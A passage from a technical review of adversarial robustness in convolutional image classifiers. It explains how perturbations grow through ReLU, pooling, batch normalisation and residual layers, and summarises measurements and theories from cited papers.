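In general, the product is exact only if the change that one layer stretches most comes out in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux calculated that if these are random directions in a high-dimensional space, a ReLU between the layers carries over only 1/π of the change, or about 32%, even with the best choice of units to switch on. A network with five linear layers has four such junctions, so if each layer has one dominant singular value, the product would be too large by a factor of about π⁴, or 97. This is an idealised case, because trained layers are neither random nor dominated by one direction.

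Computing the worst-case gain is NP-hard even for two layers with a ReLU between them, so researchers find upper and lower bounds for it instead. Scaman and Virmaux trained convolutional networks of different depths on MNIST. They compared the product of the layers' gains with a tighter estimate, which treats neighbouring layers in pairs, and with the largest gain a random search found.

| Layers | Product of gains | Estimate from pairs of layers | Largest gain found |
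|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 174 | 86 | 25.5 |
| 5 | 790 | 335 | 22.2 |
| 7 | 12,141 | 3,629 | 43.6 |
| 10 | 4,500,000 | 820,000 | 107.8 |

Between four and ten layers, the product grew about 26,000-fold, while the largest gain found by random search grew only fourfold. The search could have missed larger gains, as it did for small dense networks with only two inputs, where a fine grid can cover every possible input. At ten layers, the grid search found a gain of 17.1 and the random search only 5.8. The product for that network was still 19,248, more than a thousand times the gain found on the grid.

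The product also far exceeds the measured gain in larger networks. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) examines AlexNet's five convolutional layers with a third set of weights, for which the product is 2,510. When the layers' matrices were multiplied together at each of 500 photographs, leaving out the units that were switched off, the largest singular value of the result was between 0.2 and 1.6. For ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2023) reports a product about 40 orders of magnitude above the largest gain measured at any of 200,000 photographs. The product was already around 10²⁷ before training.

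Measuring gains only at photographs could miss more sensitive inputs between them. Khromov and Singh checked this on an 18-layer residual network by measuring gains at blends of the 1,000 images with the highest gains. The gains rose by less than a factor of two, which is too little to close a gap of that size.

### ReLU

A real network has other operations between its convolutions, and these can undo the cancellation between the two filters. In a flat image region, if the filters have no added constant, the clean output of [−1, 2, −1] is zero everywhere. When the attacker adds the alternating change ±ε, this filter turns it into ±4ε. The smoothing filter's output then depends on the operation between the two filters.

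| Operation between the filters | Change entering the smoothing filter | Change leaving it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4ε, −4ε, 4ε, −4ε, … | 0 |
| ReLU | 4ε, 0, 4ε, 0, … | 2ε everywhere |
| Keeping every second value | 4ε, 4ε, … | 4ε everywhere |
| Max pooling over pairs | 4ε, 4ε, … | 4ε everywhere |
| Average pooling over pairs | 0, 0, … | 0 |

The ReLU sets half of the change's entries to zero. This shortens the change by a factor of √2 and turns it from a pure alternating wave into the sum of a constant 2ε and an alternating ±2ε. The smoothing filter passes the constant part in full, so the gain of the whole stack is 2, twice the most that the two filters could achieve without the ReLU. A layer that never amplifies a perturbation can therefore increase the total gain by changing the perturbation's pattern.

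The result depends on how close the clean values are to zero. Suppose the first filter adds a constant b, so that every clean value entering the ReLU is b. If b is at least 4ε, the ReLU passes both halves of the wave and the smoothing filter cancels them. If b is −4ε or lower, the ReLU outputs zero everywhere. Between these limits, the change leaving the smoothing filter is 2ε − |b|/2, which is largest when b is zero.

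Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, use this dependence to tighten the product bound for a particular image. If a unit's clean value is y and a perturbation within the budget can raise it at most to ȳ, the unit's worst-case gain is

(ReLU(ȳ) − ReLU(y)) / (ȳ − y)

A unit with a clean value of −3 that can rise to 2 has a gain of 2/5. A unit that cannot rise above zero has a gain of 0 and can be left out of the calculation, while a unit with a positive clean value has a gain of 1.

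Over larger distances, ReLUs mostly shrink differences. Zou and colleagues ran pairs of photographs through trained networks before and after removing every ReLU. Without the ReLUs, the largest ratio of output difference to input difference was 12 times as high in AlexNet and more than 20,000 times as high in the deeper GoogLeNet. But two photographs differ far more than an image and its adversarial version, so many more units switch on or off in this experiment than would in an attack.

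### Strides and aliasing

Keeping every second value of the sequence 4ε, −4ε, 4ε, −4ε leaves 4ε, 4ε, or −4ε, −4ε if sampling starts one place later. This turns the highest-frequency pattern possible into a constant, which no later layer can distinguish from a constant response to the image itself. In signal processing, this confusion of frequencies is called aliasing.

The usual remedy is to remove the high frequencies before discarding any values. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) states that, for a stride of d, the signal must contain almost nothing above the frequency π/d. With a stride of 2, that excludes waves that repeat more often than once every four pixels. Moving the smoothing filter [¼, ½, ¼] in front of the stride would remove the alternating change completely but only weaken the other high frequencies.

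*Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) points out that most modern convolutional networks omit this step. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) found aliasing in the intermediate layers of an image classifier, even though training could in principle produce smoothing filters.

*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) proposes that attacks work partly by exploiting this effect. The worked example shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how much a real attack depends on it. When Zhang added smoothing before the strides, accuracy on ImageNet rose and the networks became more robust to image corruptions such as noise or blur. These corruptions are not designed to fool the network, so the gain may not carry over to attacks. Smoothing also does not protect against low-frequency perturbations, because the filter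 passes them almost unchanged.

### Pooling

Max pooling has a Jacobian with a single 1 in each row, at the position of the largest value in the window. In a window containing 9, 4, 3 and 1, raising the 4 by 2 has no effect, while raising the 9 by 2 raises the output by 2. *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction* (2016) proves that the worst-case gain is 1 if the windows do not overlap, and gives the same worst-case gain for simply discarding values.

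Overlapping windows can amplify a change, because one input may be the largest value in several windows at once. Avant and Morgansen prove that the worst-case gain is the square root of the largest number of windows that share an input. For windows of width k and stride s in both directions, the worst-case gain is k/s rounded up. With 3 × 3 windows and a stride of 2, one pixel can be the maximum of four windows. Raising it by 1 then raises each of the four outputs by 1, which is a change of length 2.

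Earlier analyses overlooked that max pooling can amplify a change when its windows overlap. Szegedy and colleagues treated it as a layer that never amplifies, and Scaman and Virmaux also list its gain as 1. AlexNet has three max-pooling layers with overlapping windows (3 × 3 with a stride of 2), so a strict bound may need to be up to eight times the product of the other layers' gains.

Average pooling is linear. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) gives its worst-case gain over non-overlapping blocks of ℓ values as 1/√ℓ, which is ½ for 2 × 2 blocks. For overlapping k × k windows with stride s, *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (2020) gives an upper bound of ⌈k/s⌉/k, which is 2/3 for 3 × 3 windows with a stride of 2.

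Average pooling offers less protection than its gain of ½ suggests. If every value in a channel rises by ε, every average also rises by ε, and the ℓ2 norm halves only because a quarter as many numbers remain. Average pooling does weaken changes that vary in sign within a window. Many residual networks average each channel over its whole grid before the final dense layer. This suppresses scattered positive and negative changes but leaves consistent shifts, such as those produced by the ReLU and the stride in the example, at full strength.

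### Batch normalisation

After training, batch normalisation multiplies the change in each channel's activations by a fixed number, γ/σ, where γ is the channel's learned scale and σ is its stored standard deviation. The layer's worst-case gain is the largest |γ|/σ across its channels.

With γ = 1, a channel whose values had a standard deviation of 0.1 during training amplifies every change tenfold, and one with a standard deviation of 4 shrinks every change to a quarter of its size. An attack can therefore produce a large effect by slightly changing a pattern that hardly varied in the training images.

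The normalisation layer also makes the gain of the preceding convolution hard to interpret. Doubling all the weights of one filter doubles the standard deviation of its output, and dividing by that standard deviation cancels the doubling. The spectral norm of the convolution may therefore rise while the function the two layers compute stays the same. As a result, the gains that Sedghi and colleagues measured for single convolutions do not determine the gain of a whole block. In federated training, clients with different data produce different means and standard deviations, which the server has to reconcile.

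In *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues found that batch normalisation reduced robustness to small perturbations by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets. *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach* (2020) attributes the harm to attacks shifting the activations away from the distribution that the stored statistics describe. Neither paper explains the harm by the layer's gain, |γ|/σ, alone. Batch normalisation also affects which weights the network learns, so comparing whole trained networks cannot isolate the effect of that gain.

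### Residual connections

A residual block adds its input h to the output of a few layers F, giving h + F(h). If J is the Jacobian of F, the Jacobian of the block is I + J, where I is the identity matrix. The worst-case gain is at most 1 plus the gain of F. Two blocks in a row give

(I + J₂)(I + J₁) = I + J₁ + J₂ + J₂J₁

The perturbation takes four routes to the output, one through both branches, one through each branch alone, and one that bypasses both and carries it forward unchanged. Luo and colleagues prove the general version of the bound for networks with skip connections, which is found by multiplying the worst-case gains along each route and adding the products over all routes.

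Skip connections make a perturbation much harder to eliminate. Sixteen ordinary layers with a gain of ½ each would reduce any change to at most 0.0015% of its size, whereas sixteen residual blocks whose branches have the same gain allow it to grow by a factor of up to 1.5¹⁶, or about 657.

With a skip connection around each of the two filters, their gains become 3 − 2cos ω and 1.5 + 0.5cos ω. Multiplying their maximum gains gives a bound of 5 × 2 = 10 for the pair, but the true maximum is about 5.06. The pair's smallest gain is now 2, which applies to a constant change. Without the skip connections, the pair removed that change completely.

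A branch can also counteract the change carried by the skip connection. For example, the filter [¼, −½, ¼] turns an alternating change into its exact opposite, so adding the filter's output to the skip connection cancels the change. The bound 1 + σ uses only the size of the branch's response, but whether a real block amplifies or cancels a perturbation also depends on the sign of that response.

### From the logits to the label

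At the last layer, an activation change causes an error only if it closes the margin, written m here. Let g be the gradient of the margin with respect to the pixels. It equals the row of the full Jacobian for the correct class minus the row for its closest rival. To first order, the perturbation changes the margin by

g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker lowers the margin most by setting every δᵢ to −ε · sign(gᵢ). Each pixel value then contributes −ε|gᵢ|, and the margin falls by ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. The margin reaches zero when

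ε = m / ‖g‖₁

With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 100, the attacker needs a budget of 0.02, or about five of the 255 brightness levels. The perturbation has the same form as FGSM, with the margin in place of the loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, the attacker likewise needs m/‖g‖₂.

The easiest class to reach can be one that scores below the runner-up. If a third class trails the correct one by 3, compared with 2 for the runner-up, but the gradient of its gap has an ℓ1 norm of 300, a budget of 3/300 = 0.01 is enough to reach it. The smallest budget that changes the prediction is therefore the minimum over all rival classes. Like the first-order rule, this formula is exact only if no ReLU or pooling window switches along the way. Otherwise, its result may be too high or too low.

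The product bound guarantees that a small enough perturbation cannot change the label. The shortest change to the logits that closes a margin of m lowers the correct logit by m/2 and raises the rival by m/2, so its length is m/√2. Avant and Morgansen prove that if L is an upper bound on the gain from pixels to logits, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of ε can change the label when εL < m/√2.

With the AlexNet product of 792,792 and a margin of 10, this guarantee covers perturbations up to a length of about 0.000009, far less than one brightness level in one pixel. Avant and Morgansen's image-specific bounds raised the guaranteed length from 0.00039 to 0.0042 for one image and a small CIFAR-10 network. The shortest successful perturbation their gradient attacks found had a length of 2.6, so the true minimum could be anywhere between 0.0042 and 2.6, a 600-fold range.

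The robustness of two networks can be compared by gain only after accounting for their margins. Multiplying the weights and constants of a network's final layer by 10 makes the gain and every logit, margin and gradient ten times larger, but it doesn't change the ratio m/‖g‖₁ or the label of any image, clean or perturbed.

The direction of a change matters as much as its size. With logits of 3, 2 and 0, adding 5 to all three is a change of length 8.7, but it leaves the margin between the top two at 1. Lowering the first by 0.6 and raising the second by 0.6 flips the label with a change of length only 0.85. Nasir and colleagues score each layer by the length of its activation change divided by the length of its clean activation. This makes the score independent of uniform rescaling, but it does not distinguish harmless directions from damaging ones.

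## Measurements of the change, layer by layer

Researchers measure the activation change at each layer to find out how much a perturbation actually grows in a trained network, not just how much it could grow. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measured this for twelve combinations of network and dataset, and found that most of the growth usually occurred at a single point. Studies from 2017 and 2018 had described a gradual build-up from layer to layer. The findings differ partly because the studies measured the change differently.

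### Growth between stages

Let Δₖ be the activation change at point k in the network and Dₖ the number of activations there. Yun and colleagues define

dₖ = ‖Δₖ‖² / Dₖ

This is the average squared change per activation, so it allows comparisons between a layer of 100,000 numbers and one of ten. The growth from one point to the next is

Aₖ = dₖ₊₁ / (dₖ + 0.0001)

where the small constant prevents division by zero. If a typical activation changes by 0.1 at one point and by 0.3 at the next, d rises from 0.01 to 0.09 and the growth is about 8.9.

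The experiment used two residual networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, and two VGG networks, VGG-11 and VGG-13, which stack convolutions and max pooling without skip connections. Each network had versions for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Most measuring points were at the ends of stages, which are groups of layers that work on the same grid. The last two were the embedding (the list of numbers entering the final dense layer) and the logits. This gave eight transitions in each ResNet and seven in each VGG network.

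The four attacks were FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for a small change that pushes the margin below zero. For comparison, Yun and colleagues cropped the images at random, flipped them horizontally or added random noise. They set a bound for each transition at the mean growth under these benign changes plus three standard deviations.

At least one transition exceeded its bound for 87.51% of attacked inputs and 3.57% of benign variants. The benign figure had to be low because the bounds came from the same three kinds of change as the benign variants. Yun and colleagues found that the largest growth value for an attacked image made up, on average, 70.17% of the total across all transitions. An even split would give each transition 12.5% in a ResNet and 14.3% in a VGG network.

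| Dataset | Network | Attacked inputs exceeding a bound | Largest transition's share of growth | Where the largest transition most often fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 89.9% | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-34 | 89.8% | 75.8% | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11 | 95.8% | 67.0% | Embedding to logits |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-13 | 96.8% | 62.7% | Embedding to logits |
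| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 83.5% | 59.8% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-34 | 84.1% | 50.8% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11 | 82.3% | 79.6% | Fourth to fifth block |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-13 | 83.9% | 77.6% | Fourth to fifth block |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 84.6% | 75.7% | Third to fourth residual stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-34 | 86.2% | 71.4% | Third to fourth residual stage |
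| ImageNet | VGG-11 | 84.1% | 53.2% | Input to first block |
| ImageNet | VGG-13 | 81.6% | 78.4% | Input to first block |

PGD exceeded a bound for 99.9% of inputs, FGSM for 93.9%, AutoAttack for 79.8% and C&W for 76.4%. The last two rates are probably lower because they include many images with almost no perturbation. AutoAttack does not change an image that the network already misclassifies, and C&W needs to change such an image very little. On ImageNet, the lowest rate for any attack was 69.0% for ResNet-18, 72.5% for ResNet-34, 68.2% for VGG-11 and 69.1% for VGG-13. Each is within a percentage point of the clean accuracy of the standard pretrained network (about 69.8%, 73.3%, 69.0% and 69.9%). If this explanation is right, nearly every ImageNet photograph that an attack altered more than negligibly showed unusual growth.

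An attack's unusual growth may partly reflect its small starting size. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, d at the input is at most about 0.001 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, whereas flipping a photograph could easily give 0.05. If both changes moved the logits by the same amount, the attack's overall growth would be at least 50 times as large. Random noise is a fairer comparison because it can be as small as an attack, but each bound combines noise with crops and flips.

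### The effect of dimension

If g is the gain in ℓ2 length between two points, then, ignoring the small constant,

Aₖ = g² · Dₖ / Dₖ₊₁

The growth value therefore rises wherever the number of activations falls. This matters most at the final layer, where the standard ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 turn 512 numbers into one logit per class.

| Dataset | Numbers entering and leaving the final layer | Growth value when the length stays the same |
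|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 → 10 | 51.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 → 100 | 5.12 |
| ImageNet | 512 → 1,000 | 0.51 |

ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as CIFAR-10, which probably explains much of why the ResNets' largest growth was at the logits on CIFAR-10 but not on the other two datasets.

High growth at the final layer can still indicate that the earlier layers have turned the perturbation towards the few directions that affect the logits. If the weight rows for the ten CIFAR-10 logits are perpendicular and have length 1, an embedding change in a random direction keeps, on average, 10/512 of its squared length, which gives a growth value of 1. A change that lies entirely in the span of those rows keeps its full length, which gives the maximum value of 51.2. With more classes, this maximum is lower.

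Dimension does not explain the other peaks. Each new residual stage has twice as many channels as the one before and a quarter as many positions, which halves the number of activations and doubles the growth value. Because this happens at every such step, it cannot explain why the step into the fourth stage stands out from the two before it. In the VGG networks, the first block turns three channels into 64. Even after pooling, its output has more than five times as many numbers as the image, which lowers the growth value there.

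The VGG peak on ImageNet could still come from a change of scale, because Yun and colleagues located the largest transition from the growth values without dividing them by the benign bounds. A layer that multiplied all its inputs by 10 would have a growth value of 100, although the clean activations would have grown just as much. The comparison with benign bounds corrects for this, because rescaling affects the growth values and the bounds equally.

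### Adding up the ratios

The 70% share is calculated from a sum, but a perturbation's total growth is the product of its gains. Three hypothetical networks, each with eight transitions and the same number of activations in every layer, show how much this difference matters.

| Gains in length | Largest transition's share of summed growth | Total change in length |
|---|---|---|
| One of 2, seven of ½ | 70% | Shrinks to 1/64 |
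| One of 4, seven of 1 | 70% | Grows 4-fold |
| One of 8, seven of 2 | 70% | Grows 1,024-fold |

In all three networks, the largest gain is four times each of the other seven, so its square makes up 16/(16 + 7), or about 70%, of the sum of the squared gains. In the second network, the transition with the largest gain causes all the growth. In the third, it contributes three of the ten doublings, and the other seven transitions contribute one each.

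A high share therefore shows that one transition had a larger gain than the others, but not that the others were unimportant. Yun and colleagues report the share only for attacked inputs. A crop or a flip might produce equally concentrated growth, so their evidence that attacks cause unusual growth is stronger than their evidence that concentration is specific to attacks.

### Gradual or sudden growth

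The older picture of steady growth comes largely from Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*. They divided the size of the activation change at each layer by the size of the clean activations:

Eₗ = ‖Δₗ‖₁ / ‖hₗ‖₁

Uniform rescaling does not change this ratio or the score of Nasir and colleagues, but it does change the growth value. Averaged over 30 attacked ImageNet photographs, the ratio rose progressively through the layers of Inception v3, a deep convolutional classifier. At the top layer, it was much higher for attacked images than for images with Gaussian noise. Liao and colleagues called this the error amplification effect.

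An average curve can hide sudden jumps. If each image had one large jump, but at a different layer, the average over 30 images would still rise gradually. Measuring by stage can cause the opposite error, because steady growth over several layers looks like one jump when a researcher measures only at the two ends of the stage.

ResNet-34 allows a partial test of whether every block amplifies the perturbation equally. Its four residual stages contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 blocks, so equal amplification would make the growth largest in the third stage. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, Yun and colleagues found it most often largest in the fourth, which has half as many blocks. Growth per block must therefore have been faster near the end for many images. The change becomes much larger by the later layers in both studies, but equal growth at every step does not fit these networks.

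Liao and colleagues also found that a smaller change to the pixels does not always lead to a smaller change in the logits. They trained several denoisers, networks that try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches the classifier. The attacks below had an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness levels and were generated without taking the denoiser into account.

| Treatment of the attacked image | Average distance from the clean image | Accuracy |
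|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Denoising autoencoder, trained to restore the pixels | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net, trained to restore the pixels | 0.0164 | 13.8% |
| U-net, trained to restore the logits | Larger than with no treatment | 69.2% |

The U-net, a network that links its early and late layers, removed over 60% of the pixel distance when trained to restore the pixels, but accuracy did not improve. The remaining perturbation grew through the layers until, at the top layer, it was nearly as large as it was without the U-net. Training the same U-net to restore the logits left more noise in the pixels than the attack had added, but the change at the final layer was close to that from random noise. The direction of the change evidently mattered more than its size, which fits Vargas and Su's finding that size did not separate successful one-pixel attacks from failed ones.

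Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for Well-Known CNNs*, followed three gradient-based attacks through five networks. In most cases, the normalised Euclidean distance between perturbed and clean activations rose sharply in the final fully connected layer. This resembles the CIFAR-10 results of Yun and colleagues, but the measurements differ because Yoon and colleagues first passed the attacked images through a denoiser. Their distances therefore combine what remained of the attack with the denoiser's errors.

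Such errors can be large. The pixel-trained U-net of Liao and colleagues changed clean photographs by 0.0150 on average, almost as much as the 0.0164 difference between the treated attack images and their originals. The sharp rise at the final layer is therefore weak evidence about how an untreated perturbation spreads.

Yoon and colleagues also measured cosine distance, which compares the directions of two sets of activations and ignores their lengths. It fluctuated through the layers and disappeared at the last one, although the denoiser did not prevent the loss of accuracy. The label can still be wrong when the cosine distance is tiny if the margin between the two leading logits is small. For example, if they change from 10 and 9.5 to 9.5 and 10, the label changes, but the cosine distance between the pairs is only about 0.001.

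### Movement from one class to another

The size of an activation change does not show which class the new activations resemble. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) examined this by finding, at each layer, the 75 training images whose activations were closest to those of a test image. For attacked images, the neighbours changed gradually over successive layers from the correct class to the wrong one.

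In a network that classifies traffic signs, the number of different labels among each image's neighbours fell towards the output for both clean and attacked images, as the network separated the classes. In the lower layers, however, attacked images had neighbours from more classes than clean images did, so the perturbation had a measurable effect well before the output.

A gradual shift in the nearest training images and a large, late jump in the size of the change can both occur in the same network, because they are different measurements. Where activations from different classes lie close together, even a small change can alter which training images are nearest.

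How deep into the network the activations still resemble the correct class depends on the attack. Papernot and McDaniel built a classifier that combines the labels of an input's nearest neighbours at several layers, and tested it on adversarial images, most of which had fooled the original network.

| Dataset | Attack | Accuracy of the network | Accuracy using neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Iterative gradient attack | 0.7% | 16.8% |
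| MNIST | C&W | 0.7% | 94.4% |
| House numbers | Iterative gradient attack | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| House numbers | C&W | 4.7% | 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | Iterative gradient attack | 6.5% | 13.6% |
| Traffic signs | C&W | 3.0% | 74.5% |

Under C&W, enough neighbours still had the correct label for the combined classifier to recover most images, but the iterative attack, which resembles PGD, moved the activations much further into the wrong class.

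An attacker can also target an early layer directly. Papernot and McDaniel chose perturbations that made the first layer's output resemble its output for an image of another class. This defeated the neighbour-based classifier on 70.0% of house numbers at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, and on 19.6% of MNIST digits at 0.3. Many of the resulting images were ambiguous to a person. Where a perturbation does most of its damage thus depends partly on the attacker's objective, and shifting the damage to the first layer seems to require more visible changes.

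The last hidden layer allows a more precise analysis because the final layer multiplies each hidden unit's activation by one weight per class. The change in a class's logit is the sum of each unit's change in activation multiplied by its weight for that class. A rise in a unit's activation therefore raises the logit if the weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

An iterative attack on ImageNet photographs made ResNet-50 predict a chosen wrong class with at least 99.9% confidence and affected these units as follows.

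| Units in the last hidden layer | Activation rose | Activation fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting towards the wrong class | 73% | 27% | +0.32 |
| Counting against the original class | 66% | 34% | +0.20 |
| Counting towards the original class | 46% | 54% | −0.05 |

The attack mainly added evidence for the wrong class and against the original one, leaving most of the evidence for the original class in place. Nine other ImageNet networks showed the same general tendency, although more than half of the units in the two VGG networks did not change.

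Similar measurements in the convolutional layers gave the same results for attacks as for random noise, so the class-related shift was clear only near the output. The shift was also specific to the network under attack. Images made to fool DenseNet-121 raised and lowered unit activations in roughly equal proportions in the other networks.

### Swapping single feature maps

All these measurements show where the change is, but not which part of it causes the error. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested for the cause by changing the output of the first convolutional layer. They computed this output for a clean image, replaced a few of its channels (also called feature maps) with the same channels from the attacked image, and passed the mixture through the rest of the network.

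Coppola and Lee studied a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 with 16 channels in its first layer. They used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Replacing one first-layer channel lowered accuracy by up to 19 percentage points on images that the network had classified correctly. Replacing three particular channels lowered it by 98 points, but most of the 560 possible sets of three had a small effect.

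The number of perturbed channels needed to seriously impair a network varied between networks. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, perturbing some sets of four of the 32 channels lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. A small network trained to tell handwritten threes from sevens became seriously unreliable only when almost half of its 16 channels carried the perturbation.

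These results are compatible with the late growth that Yun and colleagues measured. A perturbation has to pass through the first layer before later layers can amplify it, and three channels may carry most of what they amplify. However, the mixtures are artificial, because in a real attack all the channels change together. A change in one channel may partly cancel the effect of another, so replacing only a few could remove that cancellation and exaggerate their importance.

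The most vulnerable channels tended to have filters with larger ℓ2 norms. Coppola and Lee suggest that this is because larger weights amplify the perturbation more. That explanation is incomplete for a standard 20-layer ResNet, because the batch normalisation after the first convolution cancels the effect of a uniform increase in a filter's weights. The correlation may instead arise because training gives larger weights to channels that later layers depend on.

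The type of attack mattered here too. For C&W and for HopSkipJump, which uses only the network's outputs, accuracy collapsed only when Coppola and Lee replaced almost all the channels. The channels with the largest effects on the logits were still much the same for all three attacks. C&W and HopSkipJump both search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so the attacked image may lie just past the point where the label changes. Restoring a few clean channels could then bring back the correct label. This would also explain why Papernot and McDaniel recovered so many images after C&W attacks.

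## Why a very small change is enough

Measurements show that a perturbation often grows on its way to the logits, but not why trained networks have directions in which such a small change to the pixels can close the margin. Researchers have proposed five main explanations. Four would apply to almost any architecture, and concern the number of pixels, the behaviour of random weights, faint patterns in the training images and the crowding of features inside the network. The fifth concerns convolution.

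### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues start from a single linear unit, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can change every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have an average magnitude of m, the output then rises by ε · m · n. Each value changes by only ε, but the effects add up, and a larger image has more values to change.

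Suppose a unit reads all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. Each change shifts the unit's weighted sum by about 0.0003, so if every change has the same sign as its weight, the total shift is 0.96. If the signs were random, most of the shifts would cancel and the typical total would be 0.017. Matching the signs to the weights therefore makes the total √3072, or about 55, times larger. For a unit that reads a whole 224 × 224 colour photograph, a common input size for ImageNet networks, the factor is 388, compared with at most 5.2 for a single 3 × 3 colour filter.

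If this argument is right, even a model with no hidden layers should be vulnerable, and Goodfellow and colleagues found that it is. They used FGSM on MNIST to attack a softmax classifier, which computes its logits directly from the pixels. At ε = 0.25, the classifier misclassified 99.9% of the images. The error rate of an even simpler model, which separates threes from sevens, rose from 1.6% to 99%. The perturbation budget is large, but people can still read the digits because MNIST images are almost pure black and white.

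The argument also explains why training on noisy images helps so little. In a space with many dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so training on it seldom exposes the network to the direction an attacker would choose. FGSM produced an error rate of 89.4% in a network without convolution and 86.2% in a similar network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel.

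However, the evidence for the correct class also adds up across pixels, so a large number of pixels makes a classifier vulnerable only if it relies on differences between classes that are small in each pixel. Suppose the images of two classes differ by 0.2 in every value, and a classifier adds up the values and places its threshold halfway between the classes. The attacker has to change every value by 0.1, whether the image has a hundred values or a hundred thousand. In the formula m/‖g‖₁ for the smallest successful budget, the margin m and ‖g‖₁ both grow in proportion to the number of values.

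Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the near-linearity of deep networks to design, since engineers prefer units such as ReLU because they behave linearly and are easy to train. They point out that a network with enough hidden units could in principle represent a function that resists small changes to its input.

### Random networks

A convolutional network can be vulnerable to small perturbations even before it is trained. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel study convolutional networks that have random weights and sort images into two classes by the sign of a single output. They prove that, for any given image with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of bounded length changes the predicted class with a probability of at least 95%.

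If most of the image's d values are well away from zero, its length is proportional to √d, and the step is about 1/√d of that length, ignoring constants that depend on the architecture. This gives 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 photograph (d = 150,528). These figures illustrate how the perturbation shrinks relative to the image as images get larger, but the constants could make the true values much higher.

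A linear classifier shows where the √d comes from. Give it d random weights with variance 1/d. Its output on an image x has a typical size of ‖x‖/√d, and its gradient has a length of about 1, so a step of length ‖x‖/√d is enough to bring the output to zero. In a deep network, the gradient could change direction as soon as the attacker moves. The proof rules this out with three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability:

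1. The output on the clean image is no larger than some constant a.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least C.
3. Everywhere within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient differs from its original value by at most C/3.

An attacker who moves a distance of 2a/C along the original gradient therefore changes the output at a rate of at least 2C/3 the whole way. The total change is at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output crosses zero. For example, if a = 1 and C = ½, a step of length 4 changes the output by at least 4/3.

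The third lemma depends on random layers having bounded singular values. Each layer's worst-case gain stays below a fixed constant however large the grid becomes, so a short step cannot grow enough inside the network to change the gradient's direction. A larger grid also spreads the gradient over more values, so no single value has much influence.

Bounded gains limit how far a perturbation can grow, but they also keep the gradient steady enough for a single straight step to succeed. They do not protect a random network, because its output on a clean image is also small.

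The theorem covers only random weights, and training changes both the margin and the gradient. The proof requires a smooth activation, which excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold there too. It also treats the number of layers as constant and restricts how much the number of channels can grow from one layer to the next. Finally, it requires the number of input channels to grow with the logarithm of the grid size, whereas a colour photograph has three at any size.

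Mathematicians had already proved the same 1/√d scale for random fully connected networks, and the new result extends it to convolutional ones, so convolution is not the cause of this weakness either.

### Faint patterns that predict the class

Training could in principle remove such weaknesses, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that training for accuracy encourages them. Standard image datasets contain patterns, which they call non-robust features, that predict the class well but are so faint that a small perturbation can reverse them. People cannot make sense of these patterns, but a network that uses them becomes more accurate.

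A pattern can be useful to a classifier and still be easy for an attacker to reverse. Suppose that images of one class contain a fixed pattern of +0.01 and −0.01 across 3,072 values, and images of another class contain its opposite. Each value also varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, which hides the pattern from a viewer. A linear classifier can multiply each value by the sign of the pattern and add up the results. Its score averages +30.7 for the first class and −30.7 for the second, with a standard deviation of 11.1, so it is right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who changes each value by 0.02, about five brightness levels, can turn one pattern into the other and make the classifier wrong 99.7% of the time.

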